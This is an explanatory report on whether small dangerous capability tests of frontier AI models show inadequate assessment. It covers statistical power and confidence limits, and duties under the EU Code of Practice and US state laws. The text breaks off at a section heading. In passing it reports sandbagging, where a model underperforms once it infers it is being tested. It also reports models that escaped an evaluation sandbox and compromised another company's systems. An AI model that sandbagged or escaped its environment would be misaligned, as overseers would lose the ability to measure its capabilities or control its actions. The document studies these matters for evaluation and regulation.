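# Statistical power of dangerous capability tests as evidence of inadequate assessment

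## How a test can be too small to find a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release. They test mainly for the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and to do AI research without people. Each company compares the results with thresholds, which are levels of capability at which its own safety framework or a law requires a response. A conclusion that the model has not crossed a threshold is a negative finding.

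A negative finding can be wrong because the company did not test enough. A model that manages a dangerous task once in fifty tries will usually fail ten times in a row, so a tester who stops at ten may sincerely report that the model can't do it. Where a law requires the testing, can the small size of the test prove by itself that the developer's testing fell short, even if nobody ever finds the capability?

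### From a test result to a release

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the industry's own account of dangerous capability testing in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In the frameworks the report describes, a typical threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

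Developers usually begin with an inexpensive test, comparing the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model they have judged safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, they may test for a particular skill that experts think is a barrier for would-be attackers, such as knowing how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure. If the model has every such skill they can identify, they may simulate a large part of the attack. For a biological weapon, that could mean an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the work, only some of them can use the model, and developers compare how often each group succeeds. In practice the stages overlap, and developers don't always follow this order.

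A negative finding at any stage can let the developer end the assessment there. The reasoning is that a model without the skill poses a low enough risk even without special safeguards, so the framework does not require the safeguards that crossing the capability threshold would have triggered. A mistaken negative can also affect later models. If tests miss a capability in one model, its successor may pass simply because it scores about the same as a model that was already cleared.

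Developers write thresholds in words, but tests produce scores, so someone has to decide which scores count as crossing a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts of the exercise. One common approach is to use human experts as the benchmark. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert on the key tasks, the developer treats the obstacle as still in place. Until someone has made a choice like this, nobody can say whether a test was big enough to detect a crossing.

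### What power means, with a faulty car

A task is one problem or scenario that a tester gives the model, such as breaking into a particular practice server. An attempt, or run, is one try at a task. Models produce their answers partly at random, so the same model can fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth. A model's success rate on a task is the long-run share of attempts that would succeed under the stated test conditions. Testers can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from a handful of attempts.

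A car that sometimes won't start poses the same problem. A mechanic turns the key three times, the engine starts each time, and the mechanic reports "no fault found". Each turn of the key is an attempt, and the mechanic is looking for a failed start, just as a capability tester is looking for a successful attack. The mechanic's decision rule, or rule for which results count, is to call the car faulty if it fails to start even once.

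Whether three turns of the key are a decent check depends on how often the fault shows up. Suppose it shows up on one start in ten. That assumption is the alternative, the specific state of affairs that the test is supposed to detect. Three turns will catch the fault only about 27% of the time, while thirty will catch it about 96% of the time. These percentages are the statistical power of the two checks, the chance that a test detects a stated alternative when that alternative is true.

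Power can be calculated only for a specific alternative. Thirty turns have a 96% chance of catching a fault that appears on one start in ten, but only about a 26% chance of catching one that appears on one start in a hundred. Power also depends on the decision rule. If the mechanic calls the car faulty only after two failed starts, the power of thirty turns against the one-in-ten fault drops to about 82%. A developer that treats a threshold as crossed only when the model solves half the tasks is using a similarly demanding rule, and has to calculate the power of its test under that rule.

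A confidence interval is calculated after the results are in. It is a range produced by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. That percentage is not the probability that this particular range is right. After three starts without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the car's failure rate, using a one-sided 95% interval, is about 63%. The mechanic's check is therefore compatible with a car that fails to start more often than not. After thirty starts without a failure, the limit is just under 10%.

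*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for American judges, discusses an experiment in which firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never wrongly declared a match. This result doesn't show that the examiners' error rate is zero, because on a cautious calculation it is consistent with a true error rate of up to 6.5%.

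Kaye and Stern say that when a study with low power finds nothing, its result should be described as "inconclusive rather than negative". They also say that when a study had a good chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter and found none, the result can be persuasive evidence that there is little or no effect.

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, points out that cutting the number of participants makes a "no difference" result more likely without making the two groups any more alike. This gives a developer that hopes for a negative finding an incentive to test less. The usual scientific remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write and review papers, says that researchers who read a non-significant result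 as evidence against an effect must first show that the result is meaningful. The law may not put the burden in the same place.

Researchers usually worry most about false alarms. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift trials should worry more about missed dangers, because overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend that each trial be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement in performance. They also judge that the existing trials, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants. This is a position paper, and regulators don't have to adopt its 95% recommendation. But developers agree that missed dangers are the more serious error. The Frontier Model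 Forum likewise says that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an extra test.

### Misses that more data will not cure

Now suppose the car fails to start only when the engine is cold, and the mechanic tests it while the engine is still warm from the drive in. The car could start three hundred times in a row. The confidence interval would be very narrow, but it would cover only the failure rate with a warm engine.

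The first mechanic's mistake came from sampling error, the part of a wrong result that comes from chance, which shrinks as the sample grows. The mistake in the heated garage was a systematic error, which comes from how the tester ran the test, and repeating the test does not shrink it.

Dangerous capability tests are very prone to systematic error, mostly from under-elicitation, which is testing that fails to draw out a capability the model has. The tester may write poor prompts, leave out software tools that an attacker would use, or allow the model too little computing time. Safety training can also hide a capability, because a model that refuses to answer looks much like one that doesn't know the answer, and an attacker may be able to get past the refusal. Some developers therefore test versions of their models with the refusals largely removed.

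A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts may not help in that case. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company research lab, considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Every answer then reflects that strategy, which limits what any number of answers can reveal.

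Kaur distinguishes three conditions for a sound test. The test needs enough data to tell a real signal from noise. Even with a large sample, its inputs must also resemble what the model will be given in use, and good results must carry over beyond the particular questions asked.

A critic who gives a study's negative finding little weight because the study was too small is making a power argument, which directly addresses only sampling error. The number of attempts doesn't show whether the prompts were good. To establish that they were poor, the critic needs other evidence, such as the transcripts, the list of tools the model had, or a comparison with what a skilled outsider could get from the same model.

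The two kinds of error do interact, though, and in ways that help each side. A power calculation takes the test conditions as given. If poor prompting cut the model's success rate in half, the test's real chance of noticing what a well-equipped attacker could do was lower than the calculation suggests. So the calculated power is usually the flattering figure, and a test that looks weak even on the assumption of perfect prompting is in serious trouble. ("Usually", because some systematic errors run the other way. An uplift trial may hand its novices a working laboratory and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves.)

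A developer can fairly reply, in principle, that its attempts were few but very good. A small test can provide strong evidence if the developer can show that its methods separate dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a skilled attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, while a prompt from a fixed list would succeed one time in 1,000 against the dangerous model and one time in 2,000 against the safe one. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 failed prompts.

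### Finding the capability, or examining the test

The obvious way to show that testing was deficient is to find a capability it missed, as when a researcher or an attacker gets the released model to do what the developer said it could not do. This evidence is vivid, but nobody can count on having it. The capability may never become known, since the people with the most reason to look for it also have the most reason to keep quiet about it, or it may become known through the harm the test was meant to prevent.

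In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as an early case of dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together. People learned what the models could do from a real break-in, although this was not a false negative, because the models were still under evaluation.

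Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, gave an early formal account of how testing lags behind capability. In their theoretical model, tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. Testing goes wrong when this estimate falls further below the truth as systems improve, or when a long time passes between a system crossing a threshold and testers detecting it. The model's figures are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how often real tests miss dangerous capabilities.

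The later discovery of a dangerous capability is also weaker evidence of an inadequate test than it seems. Prompting methods and tools keep improving after a model's release, often quickly, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that capabilities out of reach at launch may come within reach months later. If someone elicits a capability in November, that doesn't show that a competent tester would have elicited it in May. Even a test with 95% power will also miss about one threshold crossing in twenty by chance.

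The other way is to show from the test's design that nobody could have expected it to find the capability. Turning the key three times is a poor check for a fault that occurs one time in ten, even if the car never breaks down again. This kind of proof uses facts that existed on the day the developer made its report: the number of tasks and attempts, the decision rule, and the success rate that would have been alarming. Statisticians already judge methods this way, by how often they would go wrong. *Statistical significance and its critics*, a defence of significance testing, rejects the habit of treating an insignificant result as proof of no effect because a rule that allowed it would too often miss real effects. And as Kaur stresses, a laboratory can calculate before it runs a test what a clean result would entitle it to claim, so the developer had the means to know that its test was too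 small.

The weak point in arguing that a test was too small is the choice of what rate of harmful responses it should have been able to detect. Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts in which the model produces nothing harmful. If a rate of one in 100 would be dangerous and one in 200 acceptable, this result cuts the odds that the model has the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the two rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. A critic free to choose any rate can therefore make any test look inadequate by choosing a low enough one. An authority that relies on the design of a test has to state which rate the developer needed to be able to detect, and defend that figure. Even then, it will have shown only that the test was inconclusive, and whether an inconclusive test is also unlawful depends on what the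 law required of the developer.

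## Legal duties that a test with too little power could breach

A law on dangerous capability testing can oblige a developer to test competently, to follow its published testing plan, or to be truthful about its tests. Suppose a developer runs three trials and reports that it found no dangerous capability. If the law requires competent testing, three trials were probably too few. If the developer's published plan promised ten trials, it broke that promise, and showing this takes no statistics. If it promised no particular number but stated that the model lacks the capability, the breach is claiming more than three trials could show.

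The European Union requires developers to test well. California, New York and Illinois mainly require them to follow their own published plans and report honestly. A test consisting of ten failed attempts could therefore breach EU law but not California's, depending on what the developer had promised and what it claimed afterwards.

### The European duty to test well

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the first of the four duties in Article 55(1) as a duty to evaluate models in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and calls the Act relatively vague about how to do so. That purpose still gives some reason to object to a low-power test, because a test that is unlikely to detect a risk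 is a poor way to identify one. But an authority relying only on Article 55 would have to supply most of the testing standard itself.

Most of the detail comes from a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way to meet the Article 55 duties. Signing is voluntary, but as CSET explains, regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

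Signatories promise that their evaluations will be at least "state of the art" and, in Appendix 3.1, that they will conduct them with "high scientific and technical rigour". Rigour here means that results are accurate within the test (internal validity), are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it (external validity), and are consistent when other people repeat the work (reproducibility).

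Statistical power falls under internal validity, which the drafters defined as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. They added that internal validity "may be shown by, e.g." using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power.

A developer would argue that a signatory does not have to calculate the power of its tests, and the wording favors that reading. "May" is permissive, and "e.g." introduces examples. The items in the list are joined by "and/or", and the drafters acknowledge in the same sentence that the proof will differ between risks and between methods. They could also have set a minimum by writing "including", which they defined to mean that whatever follows is the least a signatory must do, but they wrote "e.g." instead.

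But internal validity is compulsory and the examples are ways of proving it, so an authority doesn't need to show that the developer had to do a power calculation. A signatory that skips the calculation still has to explain why its negative finding wasn't due to chance. Most of the other examples, such as keeping test questions out of the training data, controlling for confounding variables and blinding the human graders, reduce systematic error. They don't address the possibility that a model that succeeds one time in fifty failed all ten of its tries by chance. Re-running the evaluation several times under different conditions and inspecting the model's outputs in detail are relevant to that possibility.

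Inspecting transcripts is probably the developer's best alternative to a large sample. If ten transcripts show the model failing at the first step every time, with no idea how to continue, they are much more informative than a score of zero out of ten. If they show the model reaching the last step in three of the ten runs, the zero is poor evidence of what the model can do. An authority that only counted attempts and ignored the transcripts would be treating one example in the list as if it were the rule. Measure 3.2 of the Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody expected. Power has no clear meaning there, because such testing has no fixed number of attempts or decision rule.

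The phrase "as accurate as scientifically possible" is also awkward for an authority, because read literally it would mean that no test is ever large enough, since another thousand attempts always make an estimate a bit more accurate. The drafters can't have meant that. Their opening principles limit the duty by making assessment proportionate to the risk, and call for an interpretation that serves the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Though the Code doesn't state it, the sensible reading is that the necessary size depends on how bad a miss would be and how much time and money it would take to avoid one. Ten attempts are therefore hard to defend for a cheap automated test, while a small uplift trial in a real laboratory is easier to defend because each participant may need weeks.

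A developer might also point out that its competitors' tests are just as small. That is at best a partial defence, because the Code's glossary distinguishes "best practice", the methods that providers themselves accept as best, from "state of the art", the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that the existing uplift trials are too small, then small trials are common in the industry but not state of the art. The developer could reply that a standard nobody has met is only a recommendation in a position paper. That reply is fair for uplift trials but weak for automated tests, where extra attempts mostly require extra computing.

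The drafters also recognised that a less advanced method is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A small test will rarely qualify for this exception, because a negative finding from a test with low power rules out very little.

### Where else test size matters in the Code

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation with state-of-the-art techniques, such as adjusting test-time compute, the computing a model may use while it works on a task. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about. If a realistic attacker could make three thousand attempts and the developer allowed three, the developer arguably has a problem under this appendix as well as Appendix 3.1. The rest of the appendix mostly concerns the quality of the testing, which an argument about statistical power doesn't address.

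The Code is firmer on resources. Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have adequate compute budgets, "including to allow for" sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. "Including" marks a minimum, so a developer can't easily blame a lack of compute for having run each task only once, because it would be admitting to a different breach. A lack of time is a similarly weak excuse, since the same appendix requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

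Appendix 2.2 of the European Commission's chapter exempts a new model from some duties, such as the duty to bring in independent external evaluators, if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that adds no material risk. A small, noisy comparison would normally favour the developer, because it tends to find no difference. The chapter counters this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, including measurement error, so a noisier benchmark requires a wider margin.

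Measure 4.1, which governs the main decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable, includes a similar margin. The margin must take into account the limitations and uncertainties of the assessment. This gives the developer a real defence, because it can argue that it knew its test was weak and acted accordingly, for example by setting its alarm at a much lower score than the threshold implied or by adding safeguards anyway. An authority therefore has to ask how much the developer's decision relied on the test. A test of ten attempts is much harder to excuse as the only ground for releasing a model without safeguards than as one piece of evidence among several.

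The Code also exempts some tests from Appendix 3 altogether. During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, often automated, at set points such as after a certain amount of training. Under Measure 1.2 these need not meet the standard of rigour, so low power alone can't put a signatory in breach. But signatories must complete a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market, and its evaluations must meet Appendix 3. They may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. A developer that used a quick mid-training check as its main evidence for release would have trouble claiming that the check was exempt.

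A signatory can breach any of these duties even if nobody is harmed or later finds the capability. It breaks its commitment as soon as it relies on a release assessment that falls short of the promised rigour. Later events can still matter, because Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. One such ground is a development suggesting that the assessment was materially inaccurate. A convincing published critique of a test's power could arguably count, even if the critic never got the model to do anything dangerous.

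### What the AI Office can see

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can see more than a developer publishes. Signatories must give it a Model Report containing all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explaining how they ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but not whether it was large enough.

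Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. They must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to justify any particular best practice or state-of-the-art method they rely on to show that they followed the Code. These records should let the AI Office find out how many tasks and attempts the evaluations included and why the developer stopped testing when it did.

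The European Commission's chapter doesn't expressly require developers to record the power calculation or the success rate they wanted the test to detect. A developer that never chose such a rate would have little evidence to hand over about it. That wouldn't prove a breach, but it would make it harder for the developer to claim that it had considered how large the test should be.

### Companies that did not sign, and the fines

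When the Code came out in July 2025, CSET reported that Meta had said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. A company that does not sign makes no promise about rigour, so falling short of Appendix 3.1 is not in itself a breach. It must still comply with Article 55, but it may do so by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. CSET expects the Code to signal how much depth and rigour regulators will want from non-signatories too. The Commission could therefore cite the Code's treatment of sample size and power as evidence of what a serious evaluation involves. The company could answer that it reached the same level of assurance another way, but it would have to argue this without the presumption that signatories enjoy.

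Signatories can make a similar argument, because the Commission can fine companies for infringing the Act but not for breaching the Code alone. If an authority shows a breach of Appendix 3.1, the company loses much of its protection, but the authority must still show that the poor test breached the duty in Article 55.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a page with the official text as of July 2026. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take into account commitments made under a code of practice.

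The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Proof of intent might depend on an internal message in which someone proposes stopping at ten attempts because twenty would probably find something. Negligence will be the more common argument. A signatory can hardly claim that it had no reason to think about statistical power, since the Code lists it as a way of demonstrating internal validity. The signatory could also have calculated the test's power before running it.

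The developer's best reply is that experts can reasonably disagree about whether a test should be able to detect a 10% success rate or a 1% one. A company that picked a defensible figure, wrote down its reasons and sized its test accordingly was probably not negligent, even if the Commission would have picked a lower figure.

The Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. This could matter in a dispute about statistical power, because it may be easier to prove that a company left failed or abandoned runs out of its answer than that it chose its sample size poorly. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. It could then run more attempts itself if it gets access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary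 findings and hear the company. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can take enforcement action from 2 August 2026, including requests for information, access to models and recalls. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California and the developer's own plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how the company assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and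 material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

SB 53 sets no standard for how good the tests must be. The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it enacted no general duty to take care in testing. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. That violation doesn't require harm or a later discovery, and the text doesn't mention intent or negligence.

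What a power argument can achieve therefore depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the developer promised twenty attempts at every task and made only ten, it broke its promise regardless of the test's power. If it promised only to "evaluate models for cyber capabilities", ten attempts are enough to keep the promise, however little they can detect. Power matters most when the developer promised quality without giving numbers.

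The evaluation organisation METR includes this kind of promise in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt to meet both the EU Code and SB 53. The template commits the company to scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company that adopted this language would bring the European standard into its Californian framework, and California's Attorney General could argue that an evaluation too small to be informative breached that framework. The company could answer that it had promised to maintain standards in general, and that one small test doesn't amount to abandoning them.

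One of the template's risk tiers also shows how a framework can settle which success rate matters. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the developer tries ten such challenges once each and counts five or more successes as a crossing. If the model's true success rate is exactly 50% and the attempts are independent, the test will miss the crossing about 38% of the time. Nobody has to argue about whether 50% was the right alternative, because the developer chose it. (METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily represent its own view of an ideal framework.)

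This arrangement rewards vagueness, since a developer with a vague framework has less to breach. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could, for example, replace "twenty attempts" with "an appropriate number of attempts". Developers do have some reasons to avoid vagueness. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, so a company that says nothing about them has a separate compliance problem. Companies that use the same framework in Europe will also want it to satisfy the Code.

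### California and misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. A developer could breach the law by claiming that a small test showed more than it did, even if running so small a test broke no promise.

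A developer can accurately report that "the model solved none of our ten tasks", but ten failures are far too few to support the statement that "the model cannot carry out a sophisticated cyberattack". A statement like "we found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold" falls between the two. It may be literally true, but readers may assume that the developer looked hard enough to find any evidence that existed. Kaye and Stern advise calling a low-powered study inconclusive rather than negative, which would avoid the problem. Guidance on how courts have treated similar claims by companies about their studies would have to come from case law in other fields.

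The prohibition has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this was one of several changes that narrowed the bill. A researcher who sincerely believed that ten attempts were enough acted in good faith, but the statement may still have been unreasonable if a simple calculation would have shown that they weren't. In practice, this makes the standard look a lot like negligence. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, although it does allocate the burden of proof for claims of retaliation against whistleblowers.

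An outsider may not have the numbers needed to argue that a test had too little power. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but not the number of tasks or attempts. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, though it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Employees who assess the risk of serious incidents can supply some of the missing information, since they likely include people who know how many times the test was run. SB 53 protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law and report it to the Attorney General.

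### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect, bringing it closer to California's law. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the first version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a ban, closely matching California's, on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management.

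An article in the National Law Review, apparently about the earlier text, describes a ban on "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements. The word "knowingly" matters a great deal to an argument about statistical power, because a developer that never calculated the power of its test may not have known that its claim was misleading. Under a rule without that word, its ignorance is a much weaker defence.

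New York could also set more detailed standards later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that authority covers how developers test, the office could set minimum sample sizes or require developers to report the statistical power of their tests.

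Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

Law firms describe the audit's scope somewhat differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit that covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied".

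On any of these descriptions, the auditor checks compliance, not the quality of the science. If the framework promises twenty attempts per task, a developer that ran eighteen might have "substantially" complied, but one that ran two probably wouldn't have. If the framework doesn't mention sample size or validity, the auditor may have no noncompliance to report, even after noticing that the tests were tiny.

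The audit could still provide important evidence. Skadden notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. An auditor will often be the first outsider with both the numbers and the skill to check them. If the auditor warns a developer that its tests are too small to support its claims, and the developer repeats those claims about its next model, the developer would find it much harder to argue that the claims were reasonable under California's exception.

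### Penalties and who can sue in the United States

State penalties are far smaller than European ones. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so ten weak tests behind one misleading report might be one violation or several. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the same limits for Illinois.

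In all three states, the Attorney General enforces the civil penalties. Wilson Sonsini reports that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California has no comparable express bar, and employees there can sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can recover the civil penalty. So a rival company or a citizen who has calculated that a test had 20% power generally can't sue for these penalties and would have to persuade a state official to act.

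The dates leave little time for precedent to build up. The Commission's powers date only from August 2026, the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the first Illinois audits cannot fall due until a year after that. Federal law could also change the position in the United States, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. A federal statute that displaced California's duties without replacing them would remove both the duty to follow a published framework and the ban on misleading statements. An argument based on low statistical power would then have to rely on whatever other law applied.

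## What a run of failures can and cannot rule out

Whichever law applies, an authority that wants to argue that a test was too small has to work out how much a run of failures can show. Suppose a developer's framework sets the threshold at a 10% success rate on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a particular practice server. The model tries the task ten times and fails each time, and the developer reports that it is below the threshold.

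### Ten attempts, no successes

If a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A developer who runs ten attempts therefore has only about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success.

To get an upper confidence limit, statisticians run this calculation backwards. They look for the success rate at which n straight failures would have had just a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

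p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 26%. At any higher rate, ten straight failures would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of happening, so the test is decent evidence against a rate of 30% or 50%. It doesn't exclude 10%, or even 25%, so it doesn't establish the developer's claim that the model succeeds less than one time in ten.

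For larger samples, the limit is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They give the rule for samples of more than 30. For ten attempts it gives 30%, which is a little too high.

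The same formula tells a developer how many attempts it needs if it wants to exclude a particular rate with 95% confidence.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Straight failures needed to exclude this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

These totals assume that every attempt fails. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 46 attempts, instead of 29, to exclude a success rate of 10%.

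These conclusions apply only to the success rate per attempt, under the test's conditions and on the kind of task the developer tested. A user who can keep trying is more likely to succeed at least once. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far a capability seen in one context carries over to another. For example, twenty-nine failures against one practice server are weak evidence that the model would fail against a server with a different flaw.

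### Presuming the model safe, or presuming it dangerous

Ten failures can count for or against the developer, depending on what the tester assumes at the start. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis and keep it until the data make it implausible.

Suppose the tester presumes that the model is safe, meaning that its true success rate is below the 10% threshold. One success is not enough to overturn that presumption, because a model just under the threshold would succeed at least once in ten attempts almost 65% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the tester has to require at least four successes in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30%, three times the threshold, would reach four only about 35% of the time. The developer benefits even more from testing less. With a single attempt, even a success could not overturn the presumption, because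 a model at the threshold would succeed 10% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

Now suppose the tester presumes that the model is dangerous, meaning at or above the threshold. Ten straight failures don't overturn this presumption, because a model at the threshold would produce them 35% of the time. Since ten failures are the best result the developer could have got, it could have known before starting that a ten-attempt test would never clear its model. To have a chance of clearing it, the developer has to plan for at least 29 attempts.

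The developer also has a reason to plan more than 29 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 75% chance of failing 29 times in a row. If the developer plans 46 attempts and allows one success, the same model passes about 92% of the time, while a model at the 10% threshold still passes slightly less than 5% of the time. Extra testing now mostly protects a developer whose model is safe, so the developer has an incentive to test more, whereas it had an incentive to test less when the tester presumed safety.

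Researchers who want to prove that something is safe usually start by assuming it is dangerous. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) assume that a self-driving car is no safer than a human driver until its record shows otherwise. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do much the same for AI models in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ask when the number of successes in a given number of attempts lets a tester conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold, and they derive exact tests and power curves that hold for small samples.

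The vocabulary changes sides along with the presumption. If the tester presumes safety, a false positive is a false alarm and power is the chance of catching a dangerous model. If the tester presumes danger, a false positive is a dangerous model that gets through, and power is the chance of clearing a safe one. Two experts could therefore both testify that a test had 80% power and mean quite different things. (In the rest of this section, as before, power is the chance of catching a dangerous model unless stated otherwise.)

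Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This supports the suspicion that small tests are common. But their abstract doesn't identify the evaluations or the thresholds, so it can't be used on its own as evidence against a particular developer. A developer could also reply that its claim implied no such threshold.

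The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't specify which presumption testers should adopt, and the European Code of Practice does so only in places, such as where it requires that a less advanced method "conclusively" rule out a risk. The developer's wording is often the best guide, because a developer that states without qualification that its model is below the threshold is in effect claiming to have excluded the higher rates.

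Presuming danger also has drawbacks. A developer must disprove a danger for which there may be no evidence, and pay for the attempts. For an automated test, this can mean running it for another afternoon. For rarer capabilities, the testing required can be impossible to carry out, as the experience with self-driving cars shows.

### Power against a model that is exactly at the threshold

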